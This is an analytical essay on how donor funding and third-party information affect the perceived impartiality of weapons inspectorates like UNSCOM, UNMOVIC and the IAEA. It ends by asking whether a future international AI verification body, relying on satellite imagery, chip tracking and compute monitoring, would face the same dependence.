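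In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The main problem was the information a donor received, rather than the information it gave the inspectors. The eavesdropping showed that a government could use an inspection body for its own purposes, though it did not show that UNSCOM was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under the plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April, most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments. Specialists who joined a single inspection would also have UN contracts. UNMOVIC could use cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with its head's approval. Its funding came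 from a small share of Iraq's oil exports under a UN programme, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2003).

The British government soon knew much less about the inspectors. In October 2002 a minister told Parliament that, "as far as we are aware", seven Britons were working full-time for UNMOVIC. The minister added that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government when it planned to hire British nationals or what qualifications they had (Hansard, 2002). Less than four years earlier, the minister's department had been recruiting the British inspectors and paying most of them.

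The new staffing rules ended governments' routine control over hiring and pay. They could not guarantee that no inspector secretly worked for a government, since someone with a UN contract may still feel loyal to a former employer. They also did little to keep experienced staff. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs. The rules were only part of the reason for the losses, because inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than a year and many would have left anyway.

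UNMOVIC still depended on governments for some of its evidence. Foreign intelligence services suggested places to inspect, and an American U-2 aircraft photographed Iraq for UNMOVIC in early 2003. Governments could therefore choose which leads to pass on, regardless of who paid the inspectors.

The Security Council, where the United States had a veto, still set UNMOVIC's mandate. The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, which RFE/RL (2003) reported had sidelined their work. The new staffing arrangements gave UNMOVIC more control over its staff, but it could not make governments wait for its results.

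Iraqi oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, so it did not depend on donors, and Iraq could not use the money to control the inspections because the UN held the account. The IAEA could hardly use this method for ordinary safeguards, since it has no authority to take a state's export revenue. Its nearest equivalent is its regular budget. Iraq wanted the money back after the old government fell. According to RFE/RL, its ambassador called UNMOVIC and the IAEA "irrelevant" and asked the Security Council to transfer about $400 million still in a UN account.

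### How the IAEA handled American claims about Iraq in 2003

The IAEA's own inspections in Iraq are a more direct test of whether a donor can dictate a conclusion. Before the invasion, the United States, the IAEA's largest donor, claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It said that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had tried to buy uranium in Africa. The United States was preparing for war partly on the basis of these claims, so it had a strong interest in what the inspectors found.

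After returning to Iraq in November 2002, IAEA inspectors visited sites, interviewed Iraqi specialists and studied documents. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for anything except rockets. The IAEA had also concluded that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic, after comparing them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. After three months of inspections, it had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion did not find a revived programme either.

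The United States gave the IAEA the Niger documents, so a donor had chosen some of the evidence, but the IAEA tested the documents and rejected them. In 2005 the United States opposed another term for ElBaradei as the agency's director general, then dropped its opposition, and he kept his job.

The IAEA might find it harder to resist donors' influence in other circumstances. In Iraq it could send inspectors to check the claims, and powerful governments that opposed the war, including France and Russia, wanted it to examine them closely. A claim about a remote site in a country closed to inspectors would be harder to test, especially if only one government had good images of it. The Iraq case also provides no evidence against bias in donors' choice of which tools to fund. The IAEA could reject a false claim about one country and still lack the equipment to discover a real weapons programme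 in another.

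## Why states doubt the IAEA's impartiality

The IAEA rejected the Niger documents in 2003, which showed that its largest donor could not dictate that conclusion. But other governments do not necessarily trust the agency. Russia has argued that information from foreign governments could bias safeguards, and Iran has accused two Directors General of taking sides. These complaints mostly point to causes other than donations, so relying less on donors might not reduce the distrust much.

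### Independence, impartiality and reputation

A body's independence depends on who appoints its head, who pays for it and who can give it orders. The IAEA acts impartially if it judges all inspected states by the same standard. Its perceived impartiality depends on whether others believe that it does.

An inspectorate can be independent, impartial or believed to be impartial without being either of the other two. Suppose one inspectorate lives off its own investments and answers to no government, but its director dislikes one country and openly inspects it twice as often as similar countries. It is independent, but it is not impartial and nobody thinks it is. A second inspectorate gets all its money from one government and treats every state alike, but hardly anyone believes that it does. A third also depends on one government and secretly warns that government's allies before each inspection.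 It has a reputation for fairness until someone leaks the warnings.

In 2003 the IAEA relied on American money but still tested American claims properly. The eavesdropping scandal ruined UNSCOM's reputation, but it did not show that UNSCOM's findings about Iraq's weapons were wrong.

The rules that forbid IAEA staff to take outside instructions protect the agency's independence, but they cannot guarantee that every official is fair. Outsiders also cannot see most of the agency's work, so governments have to judge its impartiality from what they can see, such as the wording of its reports or who supplied the information that started an investigation.

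### What suspicion does to a finding

A simple calculation shows why perception matters. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the IAEA's accuracy.

Suppose an unbiased body reports a breach in 90 percent of cases where a state has broken its agreement, and in 5 percent of cases where it has not. A report is then 18 times as likely if the state is guilty (90 ÷ 5), so it multiplies the odds of a breach by 18. An observer who started with a 10 percent chance of a breach, or odds of one to nine, would now put the odds at two to one, a 67 percent chance.

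Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the body would report a breach whatever the facts. The chance of a report is then:

- **If the state is guilty:** 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.93
- **If the state is innocent:** 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.335

The report now multiplies the odds by only about 2.8 (0.93 ÷ 0.335).

| Suspected chance that the body would report a breach regardless | Factor by which a report multiplies the odds | Observer's estimate, starting from 10 percent |
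|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 18 | 67 percent |
| 5 percent | 9.3 | 51 percent |
| 30 percent | 2.8 | 24 percent |

Even a 5 percent suspicion of a dishonest false alarm roughly halves the factor, because honest ones are rare in this example.

Better equipment from donors could make the IAEA more accurate, but it would do little to persuade an observer who thinks donors control the agency's findings. Even if the agency detected every breach and never raised an honest false alarm, its report would multiply that observer's odds that a breach had occurred by only 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.30).

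A government can consistently call the IAEA biased against a state and still quote the agency's findings in that state's favour. A body determined to accuse the state would never clear it, so an observer who suspects such bias can give full weight to a finding that clears it.

### Russia and state-level safeguards

The broadest dispute about bias was over how the IAEA decides what to inspect. Under the older method, technical criteria for each type of facility largely determined how often inspectors came and what they checked. Two countries with the same type of reactor and the same kind of safeguards agreement could expect much the same inspections.

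Under the newer "state-level concept", the IAEA considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. It draws up an approach for each country based on all the relevant information it has and six "state-specific factors", such as the country's nuclear fuel cycle and how well it cooperates. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) argues that this lets the agency concentrate on technical objectives instead of mechanically repeating the same checks. The agency needed to save effort because in five years it had taken on 14 percent more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations.

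In June 2012 Russia called the state-level approach arbitrary and subjective. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that this puzzled most people, because the IAEA's safeguards in Russia are voluntary and extremely limited. Russia was already unhappy with how the IAEA used information about Iran. In November 2011 the Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, told the Board that a report on Iran's alleged weapons research could hardly be called "professional and impartial", according to TASS.

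Russia was not alone, as many states objected in 2013 to including the concept in the General Conference's annual safeguards resolution, according to Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013). But the Carnegie Endowment (2014) names Russia as the main country asking whether third-party information would bias safeguards.

Berdennikov (2014) argued in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that the older criteria were by nature resistant to political influence, whereas the new concept made safeguards "prone to politicization". He objected partly to the state-specific factors. Anyone can check whether a country has an enrichment plant, but how well it cooperates is a matter of the Secretariat's opinion. If two countries have identical reactors and the IAEA inspects one of them less because it has been more helpful, the other may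 see this as a reward for political loyalty.

Berdennikov also objected to the use of third-party information. It could come from organisations and private individuals as well as governments, and the Secretariat alone would decide whether to use it. He warned that a government could make false allegations to put pressure on a rival. An intelligence service might also pass on leads for inspectors to check, turning the Department of Safeguards into its "branch". He wanted third parties to submit information officially and openly. He also wanted the Secretariat to disclose the origin of anything it had not learned from its own inspections, and to defend it in an open discussion at the Board.

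The IAEA had held six technical meetings with member states that year and assured them that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, that the agency would treat all states with the same type of agreement consistently, and that checks on nuclear material would remain the core of safeguards. Berdennikov welcomed these assurances, along with a promise to exclude political considerations from the state-specific factors. In September 2014 the General Conference adopted by consensus a safeguards resolution stating that a state must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures in the field.

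The dispute over third-party information continued. According to Crisis Group, Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said that the agency "does not take any information at face value" and assesses all of it independently. This describes a sensible internal practice, but Russia wanted a procedure that other governments could check. In an undated statement published by Iran Watch, Russia blamed the IAEA's problems with Iran on the lack of clear rules for third-party information and complained that years of raising the issue had brought no progress.

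The IAEA could lose a lot of information under Russia's proposal. The United States could be named as the source of the images of Dair Alzour, but an engineer inside a secret weapons programme could hardly give evidence openly. An analysis in Russia in Global Affairs observes that the Board based almost all its findings of non-compliance on third-party information. The analysis treats this as a reason for clearer rules, but this reliance also shows how much the IAEA might miss if its sources stopped providing information.

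### The leaked cables about Amano

Distrust of the Director General is a separate matter, and American diplomats gave states some reason to distrust Amano. The Board chose Amano, then Japan's ambassador to the IAEA, in July 2009. WikiLeaks began publishing confidential American cables about him in late 2010.

The US Mission in Vienna, in *IAEA/DG* (2009), described a lunch a week after the vote at which Amano attributed his election to support from the United States, Australia and France. He advised the Americans to keep the senior management post that an American held, and offered them a senior job in nuclear security. The American diplomat at the lunch said he expected US voluntary contributions to continue. The mission noted a "very high degree of convergence" between Amano's priorities and its own, and saw an opportunity to shape his thinking before he took office.

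The more damaging report came in October, when the US Mission in Vienna wrote in *IAEA* (2009) that Amano expected to make concessions to the G-77, a group of developing countries, which "correctly required him to be fair-minded and independent". But it said he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including how to handle Iran's alleged weapons programme.

Both cables are American accounts of private conversations. The diplomats had backed Amano, so they had a reason to report that he was a good choice, and he had a reason to please the agency's largest donor. John Large, a nuclear consultant, told The Christian Science Monitor that Amano might have said much the same to other powers (*WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran*). The July cable also records that Amano intended to be a "neutral, impartial and professional party" on Iran. The cables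 show what American officials thought he had promised them, but contain no evidence that he changed a finding.

The cables do mention donations. The July cable records no condition on the money, and Amano had already won the vote. But a suspicious reader would notice that a donor discussed future contributions at the same lunch where the next Director General offered the donor a job.

Amano refused to comment on the leaked cables but said he would continue to base his reports on facts, according to Fox News. When Der Spiegel (2011) asked him about American diplomats calling his election a victory, he replied that it was not necessarily a drawback if the United States saw the election as in its interests, because his job was to represent all members, "be it China, Russia or Nigeria".

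Amano was less convincing about another cable, which said a senior safeguards official had briefed the US mission after a trip to Iran. Amano told reporters that talking to member states was normal and that staff had instructions not to share confidential information, according to AFP's *UN atomic chief dodges accusation of leaking info to US* (2010). When they asked whether briefing one member state ahead of the Board could breach confidentiality, he said he would have to ask the lawyers, though an inspected state would presumably have expected him to know.

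The distrust predated the leaked cables, which gave Iran documents to cite. Iran's nuclear chief had already accused Amano of bias in March 2010, as Zee News' *UN nuclear chief biased* (2010) reported. In 2012, according to Ynetnews, several former senior IAEA officials accused Amano of pro-Western bias, of relying too much on unverified intelligence and of sidelining sceptics. Their complaint deserves more weight than Iran's because they knew the agency from the inside and were not under investigation.

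Large doubted that Amano could bias inspections, because too many people scrutinise them. This is persuasive for measurements and cameras, but less so for the wording of reports, over which a Director General has much more control.

### Iran's complaints

Iran's more recent complaints concern places it had not declared to the IAEA. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three of them and found uranium particles produced by human activity. Two places, Varamin and Turquzabad, were still in dispute by 2024. The IAEA believes Varamin was a small uranium processing plant until 2003, and that Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad.

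Iran's mission in Vienna set out its objections in March 2024 in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which the IAEA circulated to all members as INFCIRC/1183. Iran's main complaint is that the allegations came from Israel, which has not joined the NPT and has threatened to attack Iranian nuclear facilities. It calls the Israeli documents fabricated and says it had no duty to answer questions based on them.

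Iran also disputes the IAEA's conclusion that containers removed from Varamin eventually went to Turquzabad. It says the conclusion rests on one poor-quality satellite image, and that thousands of similar containers move around the country. Iran considers some of Director General Rafael Grossi's language emotional and unprofessional, such as the phrase "strongly condemn", which he used when Iran barred several experienced inspectors.

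The IAEA does not need the Israeli documents for its strongest evidence. In February 2025 it reported that commercially available images showed scraping and landscaping at Turquzabad from November 2018. Its inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found several kinds of uranium particle, some from enriched uranium. Even if Israel had forged every document, Iran would still have to explain the particles. In its note, Iran says only that it cannot exclude sabotage.

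Iran's objection to the image is stronger. The IAEA says its samples support the link between Varamin and Turquzabad, but it acknowledges that the work it thinks took place at Varamin would not explain all the kinds of particle found at Turquzabad. Particles can show that uranium was present, but not which lorry brought it.

In June 2024 Iran accused the IAEA of giving in to "constant political pressure" from a few states, according to IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). It cited a change of wording in the IAEA's reports. After Iran corrected its accounts for a uranium conversion plant, the IAEA called the discrepancy there "resolved", then reissued the reports with "rectified" instead. The change may have a technical reason, since the IAEA explains that the correction settled the plant's accounts but left uranium unaccounted for at the laboratory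 that had sent the material. Iran answered with the IAEA's own 2014 assessment, made when Amano was in charge, that the amount involved was within the margin of measurement error. Iran had also accused Amano of bias, but it had good reason to trust this assessment because it was in Iran's favour.

Since June 2025 Iran's complaints have mainly concerned the war. Shafaq News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over “biased” reporting about nuclear program* reports that Esmaeil Baqaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, said Western governments had used Grossi's "absolutely biased" report to draft a Board resolution, which Israel then used as a pretext to attack. Baqaei also quoted Grossi's statement that the IAEA had no evidence of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, and said the statement had come too late. By the end of June Iran's president had said that trust in the agency was broken,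 The Guardian's *Trust in UN’s nuclear watchdog is broken, Iranian president says* (2025) reported.

A year later, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, complained that Grossi talked about "lack of access" but had never condemned the attacks that caused it (Politis, *Iran Accuses IAEA of Politicising Oversight of Nuclear Programme*). Baqaei criticised Grossi's silence again in July 2026 (IRNA, *Iran slams IAEA chief for his silence on US attacks and threats*, 2026).

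Grossi had told the Board on the day the bombing began that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. This statement blamed no one, so it was unlikely to satisfy Iran. Iran's charge could be true even if the IAEA's measurements are correct, because an accurate report can still give someone else a pretext and a Director General can still avoid criticising an attacker. But Iranians are unlikely to think an agency fair if it reports their missing uranium in detail and says little about who bombed the plants.

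### What the complaints are about

In its March 2024 note, Iran criticises the quality of an image and what the IAEA inferred from it, but not who supplied or paid for the image. The note does not mention voluntary contributions, support programmes or donor-paid staff. Berdennikov does not object to donations in his statement either. States may have raised such objections elsewhere, for instance in a closed Board meeting.

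Iran and Russia object mainly to where the evidence comes from and who interprets it. Iran's main complaint is about information that Israel provided. Ending every support programme would not resolve that complaint, because the IAEA could receive such information even if members paid for all its work through their dues.

Donors can doubt how the IAEA uses its powers and still help it. Russia runs a support programme, so any general criticism it made of donations would apply to its own. Brazil also runs one. Like Russia, it wanted changes to the 2014 safeguards resolution, and it proposed an extra paragraph based on the Secretariat's report on the state-level concept (IAEA, 2014).

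Some complaints about the IAEA's impartiality are really about its Board of Governors. In November 2025, Russia's delegation to the Board said in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that nothing in Director General Grossi's report on Iran amounted to a request for a resolution. Russia was using the report to argue against other governments on the Board.

States' silence about donations is only weak evidence that donations do no harm to trust in the IAEA. Governments may not know which analysts and images donors have paid for. An accused state also has more to gain from attacking the evidence against it than from discussing the agency's finances. Complaints of bias are also poor evidence of bias, since a guilty state has at least as much reason to complain as an innocent one.

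Donor funding could still become a reason to doubt the IAEA's impartiality. The United States is now the agency's largest donor and has bombed facilities that the agency inspects. If a leak showed that an American-funded analyst had interpreted the images of those facilities, Iran would probably object even if the analysis was sound.

### What might reduce the distrust

Having donors from rival blocs may not be enough to reassure states. The IAEA already gets some help from Russia and China, but Russia still complains, perhaps because the two countries do so little of the work.

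Rival donors might help more if they paid for people who check the same evidence. Suppose an observer suspects that each of two analysts, funded by rival governments, has a 30 percent chance of reporting a breach regardless of the evidence. If one report multiplies the observer's odds of a breach by about 2.8, two independent reports multiply them by nearly 8. But the second report adds little if both analysts rely on the same six pictures chosen by one government. A second analyst with ties to a government might also warn that government's friends. Whether a donor is reassuring also depends on who is being inspected, since a Russian-funded analyst would hardly reassure Ukraine.

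The IAEA could publish who its donors are, what they give and which sections employ the people they pay for. Most of this information reveals nothing about any inspection. Some of the clearest figures on the American share come from an American audit. Publication might alarm governments that had never thought about the subject, but a leak would probably be worse.

If the IAEA published a list of its satellite image suppliers, a state could use the satellites' predictable orbits to move equipment when none of them is overhead. The IAEA could reduce this risk by publishing the list a year late and grouping the companies by the country that licenses them. Outsiders could then judge how much the agency depends on one government, and a state with something to hide would learn little of immediate use.

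Commercial satellite images are useful because outsiders can buy them and check the IAEA's claims about what they show. If the agency published the supplier, place and date of the image that Iran calls poor, analysts in any country could judge whether it shows what the IAEA says. If the image came from a commercial archive, they could also look for other images from the same weeks. They could not check the uranium particles this way, and a company might withhold its images, as Planet did in 2026.

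Publishing such details too early would show a state where the IAEA was looking. The agency could wait until it had raised the image with the state, as it did with Iran over the vehicles at Isfahan in February 2026. The state would then already know of the IAEA's interest, so publication would give less away, though it might still reveal how closely analysts can follow a site.

Inspected states want confidentiality too. They let inspectors into sensitive plants on the understanding that the IAEA will protect what it learns. In Majzooban's *An Interview With IAEA's Yukiya Amano*, an interviewer reminds Amano that Iran's ambassador has accused the agency of spying. If the IAEA published plant layouts or inspection records to prove its fairness, such states would have a new reason to distrust it.

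The IAEA could say whether each claim rests on its own samples, commercial images or information from another government, without naming the government. This would reveal much less than publishing the evidence itself. Russia would probably consider it insufficient, and Iran would probably still reject the findings. But the other governments on the Board, which have to vote on the findings, could see how much of the case would remain if the third-party information were false.

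## Whether an AI verification body would have the same dependence

An AI verification body would check whether states and companies keep international agreements on artificial intelligence, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a new model. No such body existed in late 2026, so the governments that set one up could decide how to pay for it before it came to rely on donations, as the IAEA has.

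### What exists instead

The closest thing to an official proposal is a joint statement on the most advanced AI models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed the statement, which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and make verification possible. The United States and China did not sign. Many of the leading AI companies are in those two countries, so a body without them would have much less to inspect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance.

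China has backed a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says the agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention any inspection powers.

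In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). But neither government can inspect the other, and experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. Each government presumably pays for its own officials, so the dialogue does not depend on donors.

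Several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, fund national institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, but these institutes generally rely on companies for access. The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The EU budget pays for this work, so the Commission does not need gifts from the companies it supervises. However, its powers cover only models offered in the EU, and Uuk reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

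Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can probably see more than a government tester who receives only the finished model. But they are there at the company's invitation, and if the company also pays them, it has more influence over them than a donor has over a cost-free expert at the IAEA.

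### What a new body would need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that known data centres are used as their owners say and checking that nobody is using hidden ones. The following table lists what the body would need to do both. Many of the suppliers listed are inferred, because the research covers the tools in more detail than who would provide them.

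| Need | Likely suppliers | Would the body also inspect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Images of data centres | Satellite companies such as Vantor, Planet and Airbus | Probably not, but it would inspect sites in the countries that license them |
| Chip records | Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the factories that make their chips | Yes, if the agreement covers chip production |
| Monitoring devices | Chip designers, makers of meters and network equipment, government laboratories | Some of them |
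| Computing power | Cloud companies and chip designers | Yes, in most cases |
| Capable models for analysis | The leading AI companies | Yes |
| Skilled staff | AI companies, national institutes, universities | The companies, yes |

The IAEA also depends on donors it has to inspect, since some of them run nuclear plants. But its largest donor, the United States, is a nuclear-weapon state and faces only limited inspection, whereas an AI verification body would probably have to inspect American companies more than almost any others.

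### What satellite images show of a data centre

Satellite images are the easiest of these to get. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses them to maintain a public database of AI data centres, and explains its method in *Methodology*. Its analysts learn of a site from sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media posts. They then study images of it from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, along with any building permits they can find. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

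The cooling equipment gives the best clue to the size of the computers inside, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units and measure the fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. From this they calculate the IT power, which is the electricity that the computers can use:

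IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document implied about 212.

The method is less reliable when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook the coolers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Product specifications show that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within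 a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value is probably between 71 and 140. If a treaty limited a site to 100 megawatts and the verification body estimated 120 from satellite images, it could not fairly accuse the owner of a violation on that evidence alone.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia. Images show builders clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025 analysts judged that the first building was operating, because some of its cooling fans had left coloured streaks in the image. Moving fan blades leave these streaks because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 the analysts saw what looked like water vapour above the towers. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power. The analysts did not see any chips. They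 inferred which Huawei models the site uses partly from what was available at the time, and estimated that together the chips match about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of computing power.

Images also help to check what companies say about construction. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from earlier that month, in which the foundations were still unfinished. Photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the permits allowed 15.

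Satellite images cannot show which computation is running. A company may use the same chips and coolers to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Images may not reveal who is renting the computers either. Even a power estimate gives only the most power a site can use, and Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

Small sites are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this figure is based on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Epoch AI, which isn't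 looking for deliberately hidden sites, estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent.

The body could easily afford the images. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent, detailed image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 an image, monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost less than $1.2 million a year. Losing access to them is the greater risk. In March 2026, Planet delayed its images of the Gulf states, including those of Ajman. The United States licenses both Planet and Vantor, and most of the sites in the database are American. A government that wanted to hide a data centre might therefore be able to restrict some images of it.

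### Chip records and monitoring devices

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes concentrating on tracking chips because hidden data centres are hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine essential to producing them. A verification body could therefore track new chips with the help of very few companies, but it could not replace ASML if the company or the Dutch government stopped cooperating.

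The body could partly check one company's records against another's. If the chip factory reported 100,000 new chips and the memory makers reported enough memory for 120,000, someone would have to explain the difference. Such checks would not help with chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 each.

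An AI verification body could check where a chip is by measuring how quickly it answers a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using such methods to enforce US export controls first, which would test them for later agreements. This would save a new body much of the development cost. But China regards the controls as an American attempt to hold it back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), so it might distrust a tool designed to enforce them.

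The body would need devices inside the data centre to learn what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Built-in features could reveal the most, but a state might not trust a rival's chip designer to make them honestly. It might also distrust the makers of separate devices. If a company supplied the power meter for its own 100-megawatt data centre and the meter read 15 percent too low, the company could hide 15 megawatts of power use, more than enough for a site of 10,000 H100s.

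Another approach is to rely on fewer trusted devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world, rather than monitoring each chip. This would produce raw evidence of what the computers had done, which someone would still have to analyse.

Most of the tools an AI verification body would use are not ready. Baker and colleagues name national AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as possible funders of the research. If the United States pays for most of that research, the body could depend on American technology from the start, even if its members share the running costs fairly.

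### Computing power, models and staff

A verification body could check a company's account of its work by running part of it again. Suppose a company declares 100 equal pieces of work and has falsified ten. If the body reruns 20 at random, it has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false piece. If it has enough computing power for only five, the chance falls to 42 percent. A supplier that lent the body computers could therefore reduce its chance of catching cheating by lending fewer.

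Owning the computers would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would cost $380 million, roughly twice what IAEA members pay for safeguards in a year, although the computers would last several years. Renting from a cloud company would be cheaper at first, but the company might learn which of its customers' work the body was checking. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters of computers that the rival parties can secure together.

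The body would also need capable AI models if it had to judge what other models can do. An IAEA inspector can measure enriched uranium without being able to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector checking an AI model's abilities must be as capable as the model. A weaker tester might fail to provoke or recognise a dangerous ability. The obvious source of a stronger tester is another AI company, but the body would inspect that company too, and the company would gain if a rival failed. The body could have models from two competing companies examine the same evidence, or it could run openly published models on its own computers, though these may be weaker than the models it has to test.

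Staff would raise a similar difficulty. Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. An engineer who joined the body for two years and kept shares in a former employer would have a financial reason to be lenient, even without hoping to return. The body could require staff to sell such shares, but it would then have to pay enough to make the move worthwhile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections possible now but labour-intensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests saving labour by inspecting only the largest sites and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

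### How far the comparison with the IAEA holds

The IAEA depends on donors because its members hold down its budget, others own much of the technology it needs, and few countries can provide that technology. An AI verification body working under the same conditions would probably become dependent too.

An AI verification body would probably have a tight budget. Members could give it more than they give the IAEA, since they would have no earlier budget to freeze. But many of the same finance ministries would negotiate its budget, and the United States, which would probably owe the largest dues, opposes international regulation of AI.

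Others would certainly own most of the technology an AI verification body used, but its founders could at least let it do its own research. The IAEA's members deliberately kept research in their own laboratories. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put its technical body in charge of developing better ways to monitor chips. A body with its own engineers could design a power meter, or at least take apart one that somebody else had made, but it could not make advanced chips and probably could not train a leading model.

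An AI verification body would also have few capable suppliers, though the number would vary by need. Satellite images come from companies in several countries, and many firms could probably build a power meter. The strongest AI models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, and ASML effectively has no competitors for its machines.

The body would share this dependence only if it needed all these tools, which would depend on the agreement. The more AI work an agreement allows, the more technology the body is likely to need from those it inspects. To check a limit on the number of chips, inspectors could count them, install cameras and return to see whether any were missing. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Much of the cost would be wages, which dues can cover. An agreement that let companies train models but banned certain dangerous abilities would require far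 more help from the companies. A complete shutdown might be the simplest rule to check, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the power was off.

Two differences from nuclear inspection would make the dependence worse. The first is that the technology being inspected changes faster. The IAEA's automatic uranium-cylinder checker took 15 years to go from proposal to prototype. Uranium did not change in that time, but AI chips and methods change quickly. Suppose that training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips today and that the number halves every year. After a little more than three years, the work would fit in a site of 10,000 chips, which is close to the limit of what satellites reliably reveal. Within a few years, a supplier that stopped updating its tools could do as much damage as one that withdrew them.

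The second is the role of private companies, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists among the common objections to an "IAEA for AI". A government that gives the IAEA a camera may have mixed motives, but it usually loses no money if the camera works well. An AI company that supplied the tools for its own inspection could lose a product worth billions of dollars if those tools revealed a violation.

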